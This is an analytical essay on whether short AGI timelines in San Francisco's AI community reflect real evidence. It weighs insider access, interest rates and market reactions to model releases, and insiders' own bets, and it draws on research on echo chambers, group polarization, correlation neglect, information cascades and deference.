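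METR and Redwood Research, both in Berkeley, across the bay from Anthropic, also offer a test of whether it helps to live near the labs without working at one. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes having access that spring to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If two nearby groups that study this question professionally did not learn the news, the average guest at a San Francisco house party probably didn't either.

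Some information leaks. A forecaster in two of the contests held before GPT-4's release already knew one of its scores, and in April the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to what lab researchers said in private. But an engineer at a party can say that automated research is coming soon without revealing any data, and a listener who hears this from three colleagues may count the same evidence three times. People who change jobs take more detailed knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, but mostly to other labs.

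Outsiders can also learn a good deal from public data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when labs started training models to reason. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Neither calculation could show how much of the progress came from AI doing the research. To study that, METR had to go inside the labs.

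## What financial markets and insiders' own money imply

Bond and share traders lose money when they misjudge the future, so market prices offer a check on what people say about AGI. Interest rates are the most useful price for this, because they should rise whether people expect AGI to bring utopia or extinction.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published this argument in January 2023 and developed it into a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract the savings that remain. Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

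r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and g is the yearly growth people expect in their consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, either from impatience or because they may not live to see it.

Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. The real rate should then be 3% if people expect growth of 2% a year, and 11% if they expect 10%. If people also fear a 5% yearly risk of extinction, ρ rises by about five percentage points, so the real rate would be about 8% even with 2% growth.

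Actual rates are much lower. In early December 2026, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid 2.95% above inflation (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026), almost exactly the rate the example gives for 2% growth. In March, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, Halperin said it was nothing like what we would see "if markets were really believing what the people in San Francisco believe" (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). His benchmark for transformative AI is growth of around 30% a year.

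Bond yields can show that investors aren't confident growth will soon explode, but they can't rule out that investors see a modest chance of it. Suppose growth stays at 2% for five years and then jumps to 10%. With the same ρ and γ, an investor certain of the jump would want about 7% on a ten-year bond. An investor who gave it even odds would want about 4.8%, and one who gave it a 10% chance would want about 3.3%, which is hard to tell apart from the 3% they would want if they expected no jump.

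The argument also tests a belief about growth, not about AGI itself. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the AI professionals in Karger and colleagues' survey expected long-run US growth of only 5.3% a year. An investor could expect AGI in 2029 and still think that regulation, construction and slow-moving employers would hold growth to 5%. Halperin said such an expectation would be hard to detect in interest rates.

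### Why yields rose in 2026

Real rates did rise over the year. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that by August the US 30-year real yield was around 3%, close to an 18-year high. Some analysts thought investors were starting to expect an AI boom. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because of expected growth.

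But AI can raise rates even if nobody in the bond market believes in AGI. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double their total for all of 2025. They were competing for lenders with the US government, which was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that expectations about future short-term rates explained much of the year's rise in Treasury yields. Those expectations could reflect AI, ordinary growth or a stricter central bank.

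### Why low rates may not mean disbelief

Chow and colleagues argued that low interest rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely for decades or that markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. San Franciscans with short timelines prefer the second explanation, and it isn't absurd. Few bond traders have short timelines, and those who do may have too little money to move a market worth more than $25 trillion.

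Correcting the price would also be risky. A trader who expects rates to soar can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other investors agree, and clients or lenders may not wait that long. A trader who expects extinction can profit only if other investors start to expect it too before it happens.

Halperin replies that markets do look far ahead. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published an essay, written as a memo from June 2028, that described AI destroying office jobs and consumer spending. Share prices fell soon afterward. If the essay caused the fall, which is uncertain, investors were taking at least one drastic AI scenario seriously.

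The rule also treats the whole economy as one person who shares in all the growth. If AI enriches shareholders and puts other people out of work, many of those people will want to save more. Some of the startup employees whom Sun described were already doing this. They have short timelines, and their saving pushes interest rates down.

Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth "is not really one thing". The rule assumes that a richer person gets less out of each extra dollar. That assumption may fail if AI creates things that nobody can buy today. For example, someone who expects a treatment for aging to go on sale in 2035 has a strong reason to save for it.

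### Bond yields when labs release new models

If investors think AI will transform the economy, news about how fast it is improving should move bond yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), now revised to cover releases through December 2025, tested this on 30 dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields unexpectedly fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

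Other news also moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. The result for 30 days on either side was weaker, at 13%.

They then sorted the releases by whether the median AGI forecast on the site Metaculus had moved earlier or later around the date. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast had moved earlier. For these, the chance of such an extreme result was under 1% over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Dropping any single date made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

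In a simple model like the one behind the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that is about 1.5 points, or most of the economy's normal growth. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI models led investors to expect almost no growth. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the economic model's assumptions are implausible.

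They discuss several other explanations. AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares, so that people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. Or the rich may gain most and save most of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default mostly stayed on its usual path around the releases, which counts against that explanation. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. This difference would make sense if investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how good it is.

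Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the title's question with "No" when the first version of the paper came out. The 2026 version concludes that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI news moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Both readings are defensible, but the finding weakens the argument that low interest rates are evidence against San Francisco's short timelines. If good news about AI lowers yields, low yields can't show that investors don't believe in transformative AI.

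Evidence for the rule itself is also mixed. Chow and colleagues found that real rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth. But several earlier studies, most of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Bond prices reflect the beliefs of investors all over the world, so how San Francisco's believers invest their own money is a better test of whether they mean what they say. The biggest bet belongs to Aschenbrenner, whose fund had gained more than 1,000% by June 2026 and held $45 billion at its peak in early July. By July 30 it held around $10 billion, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). Chip shares had fallen and lenders wanted more cash, so he had to sell the investment firm Citadel, at a discount, all the shares he had bought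 with borrowed money.

The fund's leverage was reportedly as high as 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 25% fall wipes out that dollar, even if the shares recover a month later. There had been no sudden bad news about AI progress, and in the same week more than a thousand lab employees signed Pacing the Frontier. The collapse shows why a trader with the right long-term view may be unable to correct a market price.

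The fund's earlier gains were equally poor evidence for AGI by 2027. It owned companies such as SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Their shares rise when customers order more chips and data centers, whether or not the result is AGI.

The fund is better evidence that Aschenbrenner is sincere. By August he had returned with a $400 million bet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*. He had rebuilt a large portfolio of AI shares and options before they fell again in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. In November he was exploring a relaunch that would again use borrowed money. Still, a fund manager invests other people's money as well as his own, and usually keeps a share of the gains without having to repay the losses.

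### Bets, pensions and employee shares

A bet on a date tests beliefs about timelines more directly than a fund does, but few insiders have made one in public. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until that October, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone who is at least 91% sure of winning or who values the publicity.

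In 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 as a bet on whether AI would end the world by 2030. If it hasn't, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. In effect, he borrowed at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, far above what the US government was paying. Chow and colleagues would expect someone who fears extinction to borrow on such terms, although $100 is too small a sum to be strong evidence of what he believes.

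Some people have changed their retirement plans. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he puts nothing into a retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, told the same reporter that by the time he could draw on such savings, he expected everything to be automated, if people were still alive. Both men are giving up a tax break because of their beliefs, but neither works at a frontier lab. Nobody seems to have counted how many lab employees do the same, and reporters have little reason to write about employees who keep saving for retirement.

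Employees' shares in their own companies are worth far more, but are weaker evidence about timelines. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, although the company had authorized sales of more than $10 billion. An employee who kept her shares may have expected AGI by 2028, or she may have expected OpenAI to sell a lot of software, wanted to put off a tax bill, or wanted something that would pay out if AI took her job. That last reason makes sense even for someone who gives AGI a 10% chance.

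Selling is just as ambiguous. A seller may have lost faith or want a house and a less risky portfolio. He may also have very short timelines and want to spend the money while it still matters, or think that a government would seize or heavily tax the profits of a company that built AGI.

### Share prices and AGI dates

AI share prices can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive either. Chow and colleagues point out that AGI might raise companies' future profits but would also raise the interest rate that investors use to value those profits today. At a real rate of 3%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $74 now. At 11% it is worth about $35, so expected profits would have to more than double to keep the share price the same. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly didn't move unusually around model releases, including those that shortened AGI forecasts.

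The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 does not show that short timelines are wrong. Investors may have decided that data centers cost too much, that competition would keep prices low, or that bonds paying almost 3% above inflation were a better investment. They could believe any of these without expecting AGI to arrive later. A boom wouldn't show that short timelines are right either, because investors would also pay more for a company that sold ordinary office software to half the world.

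A financial bubble and a bubble of opinion can still reinforce each other. When shares rise, believers have more money to fund startups and hire people who agree with them, and friends who doubted them feel foolish. A crash can make the same belief embarrassing within a month, even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

A long crash could also delay AGI. Labs pay for much of their computing power with investors' money, so they would train fewer models and run fewer experiments if investment fell. A forecast of AGI by 2029 could then be wrong because the money ran out, even if the forecaster had judged the technology correctly.

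## Experiments and theory on echo chambers and group polarization

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that bubbles and echo chambers are different problems, and that the cure for one can make the other worse. Critics of San Francisco's AI scene use the two terms interchangeably.

An epistemic bubble is a group that has left out relevant outside voices, often by accident. Nguyen, a philosopher, imagines someone whose news comes entirely from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. That person would learn about everything new in opera and ballet, but might miss what was happening in rap, or fail to notice the country sliding into fascism, even though none of the professors had said anything false. Nguyen writes that friends make "poor information networks."

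An echo chamber is a group whose members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. In Nguyen's definition, members trust one another far more than they trust anyone else, and to belong they must accept certain core beliefs, which include reasons for the distrust. Nguyen modeled this definition on a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who gave his listeners a ready explanation of why anyone who contradicted him was dishonest. A leader can also predict outsiders' criticism, so that when it comes, his followers have a new reason to trust him. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption.

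Someone in an epistemic bubble needs only the missing information to get out. In an echo chamber, the same information does nothing or strengthens the belief, because members have already heard why they should ignore it. To leave, they would have to set aside their views about whom to trust and start again, which Nguyen calls a "social epistemic reboot". Few people have any reason to try, but Nguyen gives the example of Derek Black, who did. Black's father raised him to be a neo-Nazi leader. At college, a Jewish student kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust, and Black eventually gave up the whole ideology.

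Distrusting outsiders is sometimes justified. As Nguyen points out, an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. So even a group shown to be an echo chamber could be correct about AGI.

### French students and two cities in Colorado

Psychologists have studied a related problem, group polarization, for more than half a century. It is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after a discussion than before it.

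Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published the classic experiment on group polarization in 1969. Their subjects were 140 male secondary school students in France, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students rated statements about Charles de Gaulle or about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3, then talked in small groups until they agreed on a joint rating. Average opinion moved further in the direction it already leaned. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude report in *Group-Induced Extremization* that the average for de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, while the average for Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09.

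The shift was still there when the students gave private ratings afterward, so they were not merely going along with the group while the others were watching. Brauer (2001) likewise describes polarization in both group judgments and individual members' judgments. But the shifts were small. The larger one covered 8% of the scale and left the students far closer to neutral than to the hostile end.

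Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado, some from mostly liberal Boulder and some from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They met in groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Boulder's liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives of Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

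If timelines work the same way, engineers who start out thinking AGI is likely by 2030 will come to think it very likely after talking with one another, and a department of skeptical professors will end up finding it absurd. The gap between the two groups would widen even if neither learned anything new about AI.

### Why groups move

One explanation for group polarization is that members pool their arguments. Suppose three friends all lean toward short timelines, one because of scaling laws, one because of coding agents and one because of chip orders. After an hour of talking, each has three reasons instead of one and has heard few arguments against short timelines. Each may be responding sensibly to what the others said, but a like-minded group supplies a lopsided sample of the arguments.

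The other main explanation is social comparison. People like to be at least as committed as their friends to whatever the group values, so they shift their views when they learn where the others stand, even without hearing a new argument. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether both explanations were necessary. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments are enough, against critics who thought that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments only make it easier.

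The two theories make opposite predictions about a group split evenly between two camps. The camps should move apart if people mainly compare themselves with their own side, but closer together if people respond to arguments, because each camp hears points it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates, in which the camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics, presumably because the students had already heard most of the arguments.

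That last result suggests that a debate between a lab researcher and a well-read skeptic is less likely to produce a big shift in views, because they probably already know each other's arguments. A newcomer to the subject has more to learn from either of them.

Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people stated their own view of an issue and how often they heard other people's. Those who stated their view more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. Someone who keeps explaining at parties why AGI will arrive by 2029 may therefore become surer of it just through repetition.

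Some apparent polarization occurs because dissenters move toward the majority, which can make a group's average more extreme even when no member becomes more extreme. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who rate something +5, +2, +1 and −2, for an average of +1.5. After they talk, the dissenter moves to 0 and nobody else changes, so the average rises to +2. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the published effect came from minorities joining majorities in this way.

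The same thing could easily happen with timelines. Suppose four housemates expect AGI in 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2060, an average of 2037.5. If the last one changes their forecast to 2040, the average falls by five years, though the other three are no more extreme than before. A survey that reported only the house's average would not show that just one person had moved.

### Students forecasting the year 2000

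Opinions about de Gaulle are very different from forecasts, but one early experiment used forecasts. For *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*, Lamm and Trommsdorff asked 46 male students in Mannheim, West Germany, in the 1970s how likely 14 desirable developments were by 2000, such as a work week of 30 hours or less for all wage earners and peace between Israelis and Arabs. A few months later, 33 of the students discussed the questions in nine groups, with up to seven minutes to agree on each probability, while the other 13 answered again on their own.

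| Average distance from 50% | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average forecast before, joint forecast after | 19 points | 28 points |
| Individual forecasts of students in groups | 28 points | 29 points |
| Individual forecasts of students who worked alone | 28 points | 24 points |

The last figure in the second row comes from forecasts the students made privately after the discussion. The groups' forecasts became much more extreme, but the students' own forecasts hardly did. Both results are possible because averaging opposing forecasts hides how confident each student is. If one student says 20% and another says 80%, their average is 50%, which looks like total uncertainty. If both then settle on 80%, the average is much more extreme, though neither student is more confident than before.

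Discussion also didn't make the students more optimistic or pessimistic about the future, although an earlier experiment had found that groups grew more pessimistic about risky decisions. It did seem to preserve their confidence. Students who answered alone became less confident the second time, while those in groups stayed about as confident as before. The group members whom others ranked as most persuasive changed their own forecasts least.

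This is only one small study, but it suggests that social influence plays a smaller role than critics of San Francisco's AI timelines usually assume. Friends who talk about AGI every week might keep one another from reconsidering their forecasts without making anyone's predicted date earlier.

### When discussion improves estimates

Most polarization experiments involve brief conversations about questions that have no checkable answer. French students who rated de Gaulle in one experiment, for example, could never find out whether they had rated him too highly. People at an AI lab talk to the same colleagues for years, and they regularly find out whether their earlier guesses about a model were right.

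The effect also depends on who takes part and how the discussion is structured. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a varied sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material and discusses policy in moderated groups. Across 2,601 cases of a group discussing an issue, it finds no routine or strong polarization.

Discussion can make people's answers more accurate when a question has a right answer. In a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's original guesses.

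Discussion has also improved forecasts of real events. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world affairs alone or in online teams. In the first year, the teams were about 23% more accurate. The project also identified the first superforecasters. Its questions usually had answers within months, and every forecaster received a score.

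Forecasting AGI falls between a question of opinion, like one about de Gaulle, and a question of checkable fact, like one about the Eiffel Tower. It has a right answer, but nobody will know it until AGI arrives or many years pass without it. AI researchers get quick feedback on their predictions about benchmarks and almost none on their predicted dates for AGI. Conversation in San Francisco might therefore make people better at predicting next year's models but overconfident about 2030.

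### Believers in short timelines

The best-known believers in short timelines hear from critics. Scott Alexander has argued with Gary Marcus for years, and Andrej Karpathy argued for longer timelines on a podcast that many lab staff follow. So the forecasters and writers are probably not in an epistemic bubble on the main arguments about AI. We know much less about ordinary engineers, who may be too busy to follow these debates.

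They could still have gaps like those of Nguyen's art lover. A circle of programmers will hear about a better coding agent within hours, but may never meet a hospital administrator who could explain why her staff haven't adopted the last one. Such gaps would affect forecasts about the economy more than those about what models can do.

A group can hear from its critics and still be an echo chamber, depending on how its members explain the critics' disagreement. Nguyen faults several studies that found people read news from both political sides and concluded from this that echo chambers were a myth.

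Some of the believers' explanations are fair. When Alexander complained that Marcus kept choosing tasks that the next model could do, he was criticizing a record that anyone can check. But the joke that people who don't know AGI is coming are "NPCs" dismisses outsiders without considering anything they have said. A lab researcher's suggestion that academics stay skeptical to protect their funding is somewhere in between, because it may be true of some academics but could be used against any of them.

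*Situational Awareness* contains a mild form of what Begby describes. Aschenbrenner warned readers that the believers might seem crazy, and said that people had laughed at the same few hundred before and been wrong. This prepares readers for hearing someone laugh at AGI. But he also gave figures for computing power that a skeptic could look up, which a cult leader would be unlikely to do.

The strongest evidence against calling the whole community an echo chamber is that people can disagree and stay in the community. Karpathy and Sutskever kept their reputations after giving longer timelines, and Anthropic let METR's researchers in after METR had criticized one of its staff surveys.

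But all of these critics are insiders in the broad sense. Believers who change their minds in response to evidence from METR might not do so for equally good evidence from a Princeton economist. A direct test would show lab employees the same argument under different authors' names and see whether they rated it differently. No such study seems to exist.

Evidence that discussion shortens timelines is also mostly anecdotal. Recollections such as Eli Lifland's and Jasmine Sun's can't separate the influence of friends from the effect of AI news in the same months.

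Surveys offer some indirect evidence against strong polarization. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found no large gap between forecasts from the AI industry and those from universities. Strong polarization within each group should have produced one. The panel's experts and superforecasters also moved closer together between 2025 and 2026 in their ratings of AI's impact. The panel has too few people from frontier labs to show how views changed there.

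The closest thing to an experiment on AI forecasters was about AI risk rather than timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the two groups remained far apart.

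This result is evidence against the idea that either side is in a simple bubble, because eight weeks of exposure should have ended it. But it doesn't prove that they were in echo chambers, since two people can trust each other completely and still disagree about how to extrapolate from a world without AGI to one with it.

The best evidence against the echo chamber explanation is that some believers in short timelines have changed their minds when progress fell short of their expectations. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo lengthened their timelines after a disappointing 2025, and they published the changes even though critics were bound to mock them. Members of an echo chamber would more likely have explained away the slow progress. Elon Musk, by contrast, moved his deadline back when it passed. Most lab employees have never published a forecast, so nobody can tell which pattern they follow.

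### Skeptics in universities and the media

Nguyen suspects that echo chambers have formed in some academic subdisciplines, as well as around CrossFit and particular diets. Skeptics of short timelines should therefore face the same questions.

Some academics look as though they have been in a bubble. The people at the NeurIPS conference who didn't know what AGI stood for can hardly have rejected the arguments for its arriving soon, since they probably hadn't heard them. The large surveys of AI researchers are also consistent with a bubble that popped. Their median date for machines that can do every task fell sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out in between. Researchers who had learned to distrust everything from the labs would not have moved so far after seeing one company's products. (A well-informed researcher might have moved just as far, of course, if the products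 were a real surprise.)

Journalists and critics hear plenty from the labs, so what matters is how they interpret it. Asking whether a claim is just marketing, as Sun's editors do, is sensible when a company is selling shares. But it becomes a way of avoiding evidence if a lab's good news and its warnings are both always dismissed as advertising. A reader who thinks this way can't learn anything from a lab, even when it tells the truth. Outside tests such as METR's are useful to this reader only if he doesn't also regard METR as part of the industry.

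Discussion may push academics toward skepticism, but the evidence for this is no better than the evidence for group polarization in San Francisco. Academics have told interviewers about pressure to sound critical, and social comparison should make a group under that pressure more skeptical. But nobody has measured professors' timelines before and after they joined a department.

Skeptics have a mixed record of changing their minds. Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was an improvement but shifted to a claim that was harder to check, while the expert panel slightly raised its estimates of AI's impact. Skeptics' updates are often harder to detect than believers', because many skeptics never gave a date. Kokotajlo publicly moved his forecast from 2028 to 2030, but there would be no record if a professor privately moved from "not in my lifetime" to "maybe by 2045."

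## How much agreement among insiders counts as evidence

Aschenbrenner estimates that a few hundred people saw AGI coming before everyone else. Agreement among that many well-informed people seems like evidence in itself, whether or not they form an echo chamber. How much it should count depends on how many separate reasons they have between them and how they came to be in the same group.

### Ten colleagues and one experiment

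Suppose an engineer gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns of an experimental result that is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. Her odds should double to 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance.

Suppose instead that she hears only that ten colleagues have each seen a result of that strength. If the ten results are unrelated, she should double her odds ten times, to 256 to 1, or over 99%. But if they all saw the same result, she should double her odds only once, to 33% as before, even though the ten conversations could sound exactly the same.

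Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent forecasts a group's average is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. The formula assumes everyone is equally accurate. A group of 300 people counts as about two independent people if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1.

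Adding more insiders hardly strengthens the evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size counts as no more than two independent forecasters. Adding one outsider who was as accurate as a typical insider, and whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would raise the total from two to three.

Nobody can calculate how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI are until AGI arrives, but forecasts of nearer events suggest that the correlation isn't small. Most of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey underestimated AI revenue in 2025, and another 421 readers of the same newsletter would probably have made the same mistake.

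### Hearing one source four times

People could correct for shared sources if they noticed them. To test whether they do, Enke and Zimmermann (2019, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*) paid volunteers in Bonn, mostly students, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75.

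One group of students saw those four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12, followed by the average of 12 with each of the other estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the original estimates from the averages. If 12 and another number average 10.5, for example, the other number is 9. But a student who just averaged the four messages would give too much weight to the 12, which was part of all of them, and get 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

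The students knew exactly how the messages were produced and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. Even so, in nine of the ten rounds the two groups' answers differed significantly in the direction expected from double counting. Most students corrected for the shared source either almost completely or hardly at all. Enke and Zimmermann report that the median student who saw the averaged messages scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). Tripling the pay made students think for longer but didn't improve their answers.

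The error almost disappeared when there were only two computers, and most students avoided it when they saw both kinds of message in turn. Students with better grades and test scores also made it less often, so AI researchers may do better than the average student. But their problem is harder because, unlike the students, they have no diagram of who has been talking to whom.

Double counting can push people toward the truth or away from it. The container in that round held 10 items, so the students who made the mistake came closer to the truth. Over many rounds the error averages out, but people's beliefs swing too far toward whatever the shared source reports. If a community gives too much weight to one forecaster, its timelines will err in the same direction as that person's, whether too short or too long.

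### How a crowd can follow two people

A group can also waste its evidence when every member has some of their own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in.

In a simple model, people decide one at a time whether to join an AI lab. Each has a private hint about whether joining is a good idea, and the hint has a 70% chance of being right. They can see what earlier people chose but not what hints those people had. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

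Suppose people decide one at a time whether to join an AI lab, and each has a private hint about whether to join and can see the earlier choices. Ann goes first and follows her hint, so Bob can tell what it was. If his hint agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he flips a coin. If Ann and Bob both join, Carol should join too, even if her hint is against it, because their two choices outweigh it. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, so the fourth person is in the same position as Carol, as is everyone after that. In this way, an informational cascade may lead a thousand people to join a lab because of Ann's hint and Bob's coin flip.

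By the tenth person, a cascade has almost certainly begun. If each hint is right 70% of the time, the formula from Bikhchandani and colleagues implies that the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, hardly better than Ann's 30% chance of being wrong on her own. If 101 people instead shared their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

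Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in a laboratory in 1997. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, then announced which urn they thought it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where one was possible. Hung and Plott replicated the finding in *Information Cascades*. But in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their results much better than the reasoning the theory assumes. Someone who follows her own signal may do a little worse, but the people after her learn something from her choice. Real groups may therefore waste less information than the theory predicts.

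The theory applies better to careers than to forecasts. A doctoral student at Berkeley who sees half her cohort leave for AI labs knows what they chose, but perhaps not why. A colleague who forecasts 2030 tells her more than a yes or no would, and she can ask him for his reasons. If people share their reasons, enough contrary evidence will change the group's view.

A small piece of public news can also end a cascade, because everyone in it is relying on very little information. By contrast, a group that punishes dissenters tends to become more stable over time. The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their dates sharply after a single report from METR in November 2026. That might be a cascade breaking, but careful forecasters with plenty of their own evidence would also have reacted to a report with that much inside access.

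### Who defers to whom

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people in AI safety who quoted a timeline had worked one out themselves. They might be treating one another's views as independent when those views all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke recommended that people say whose forecast they were relying on, so that listeners could avoid counting the same forecast twice.

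A reader who replied to Clarke remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. They had heard it from smart people they trusted. The reader asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis. So they may all have been mostly repeating one opinion. But Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later.

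Clarke then surveyed users of two online forums where AI safety researchers post, asking whom they deferred to most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports answers from 91 people. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions.

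The answers were more varied than Clarke had expected, which counts somewhat against the idea that all timelines come from ten people. But anyone could take the survey, and some respondents may have claimed to have formed their own view because that sounds better than borrowing one. Independent and borrowed views are also hard to tell apart. Another reader pointed out to Clarke that accepting a technical argument can still be deference, because the person who passes it on has chosen which arguments to repeat and may leave out the best objections.

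Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who had more hands-on experience with the newest models. That was sensible, but anyone who deferred to both Cotra and Greenblatt was partly counting Greenblatt's view twice.

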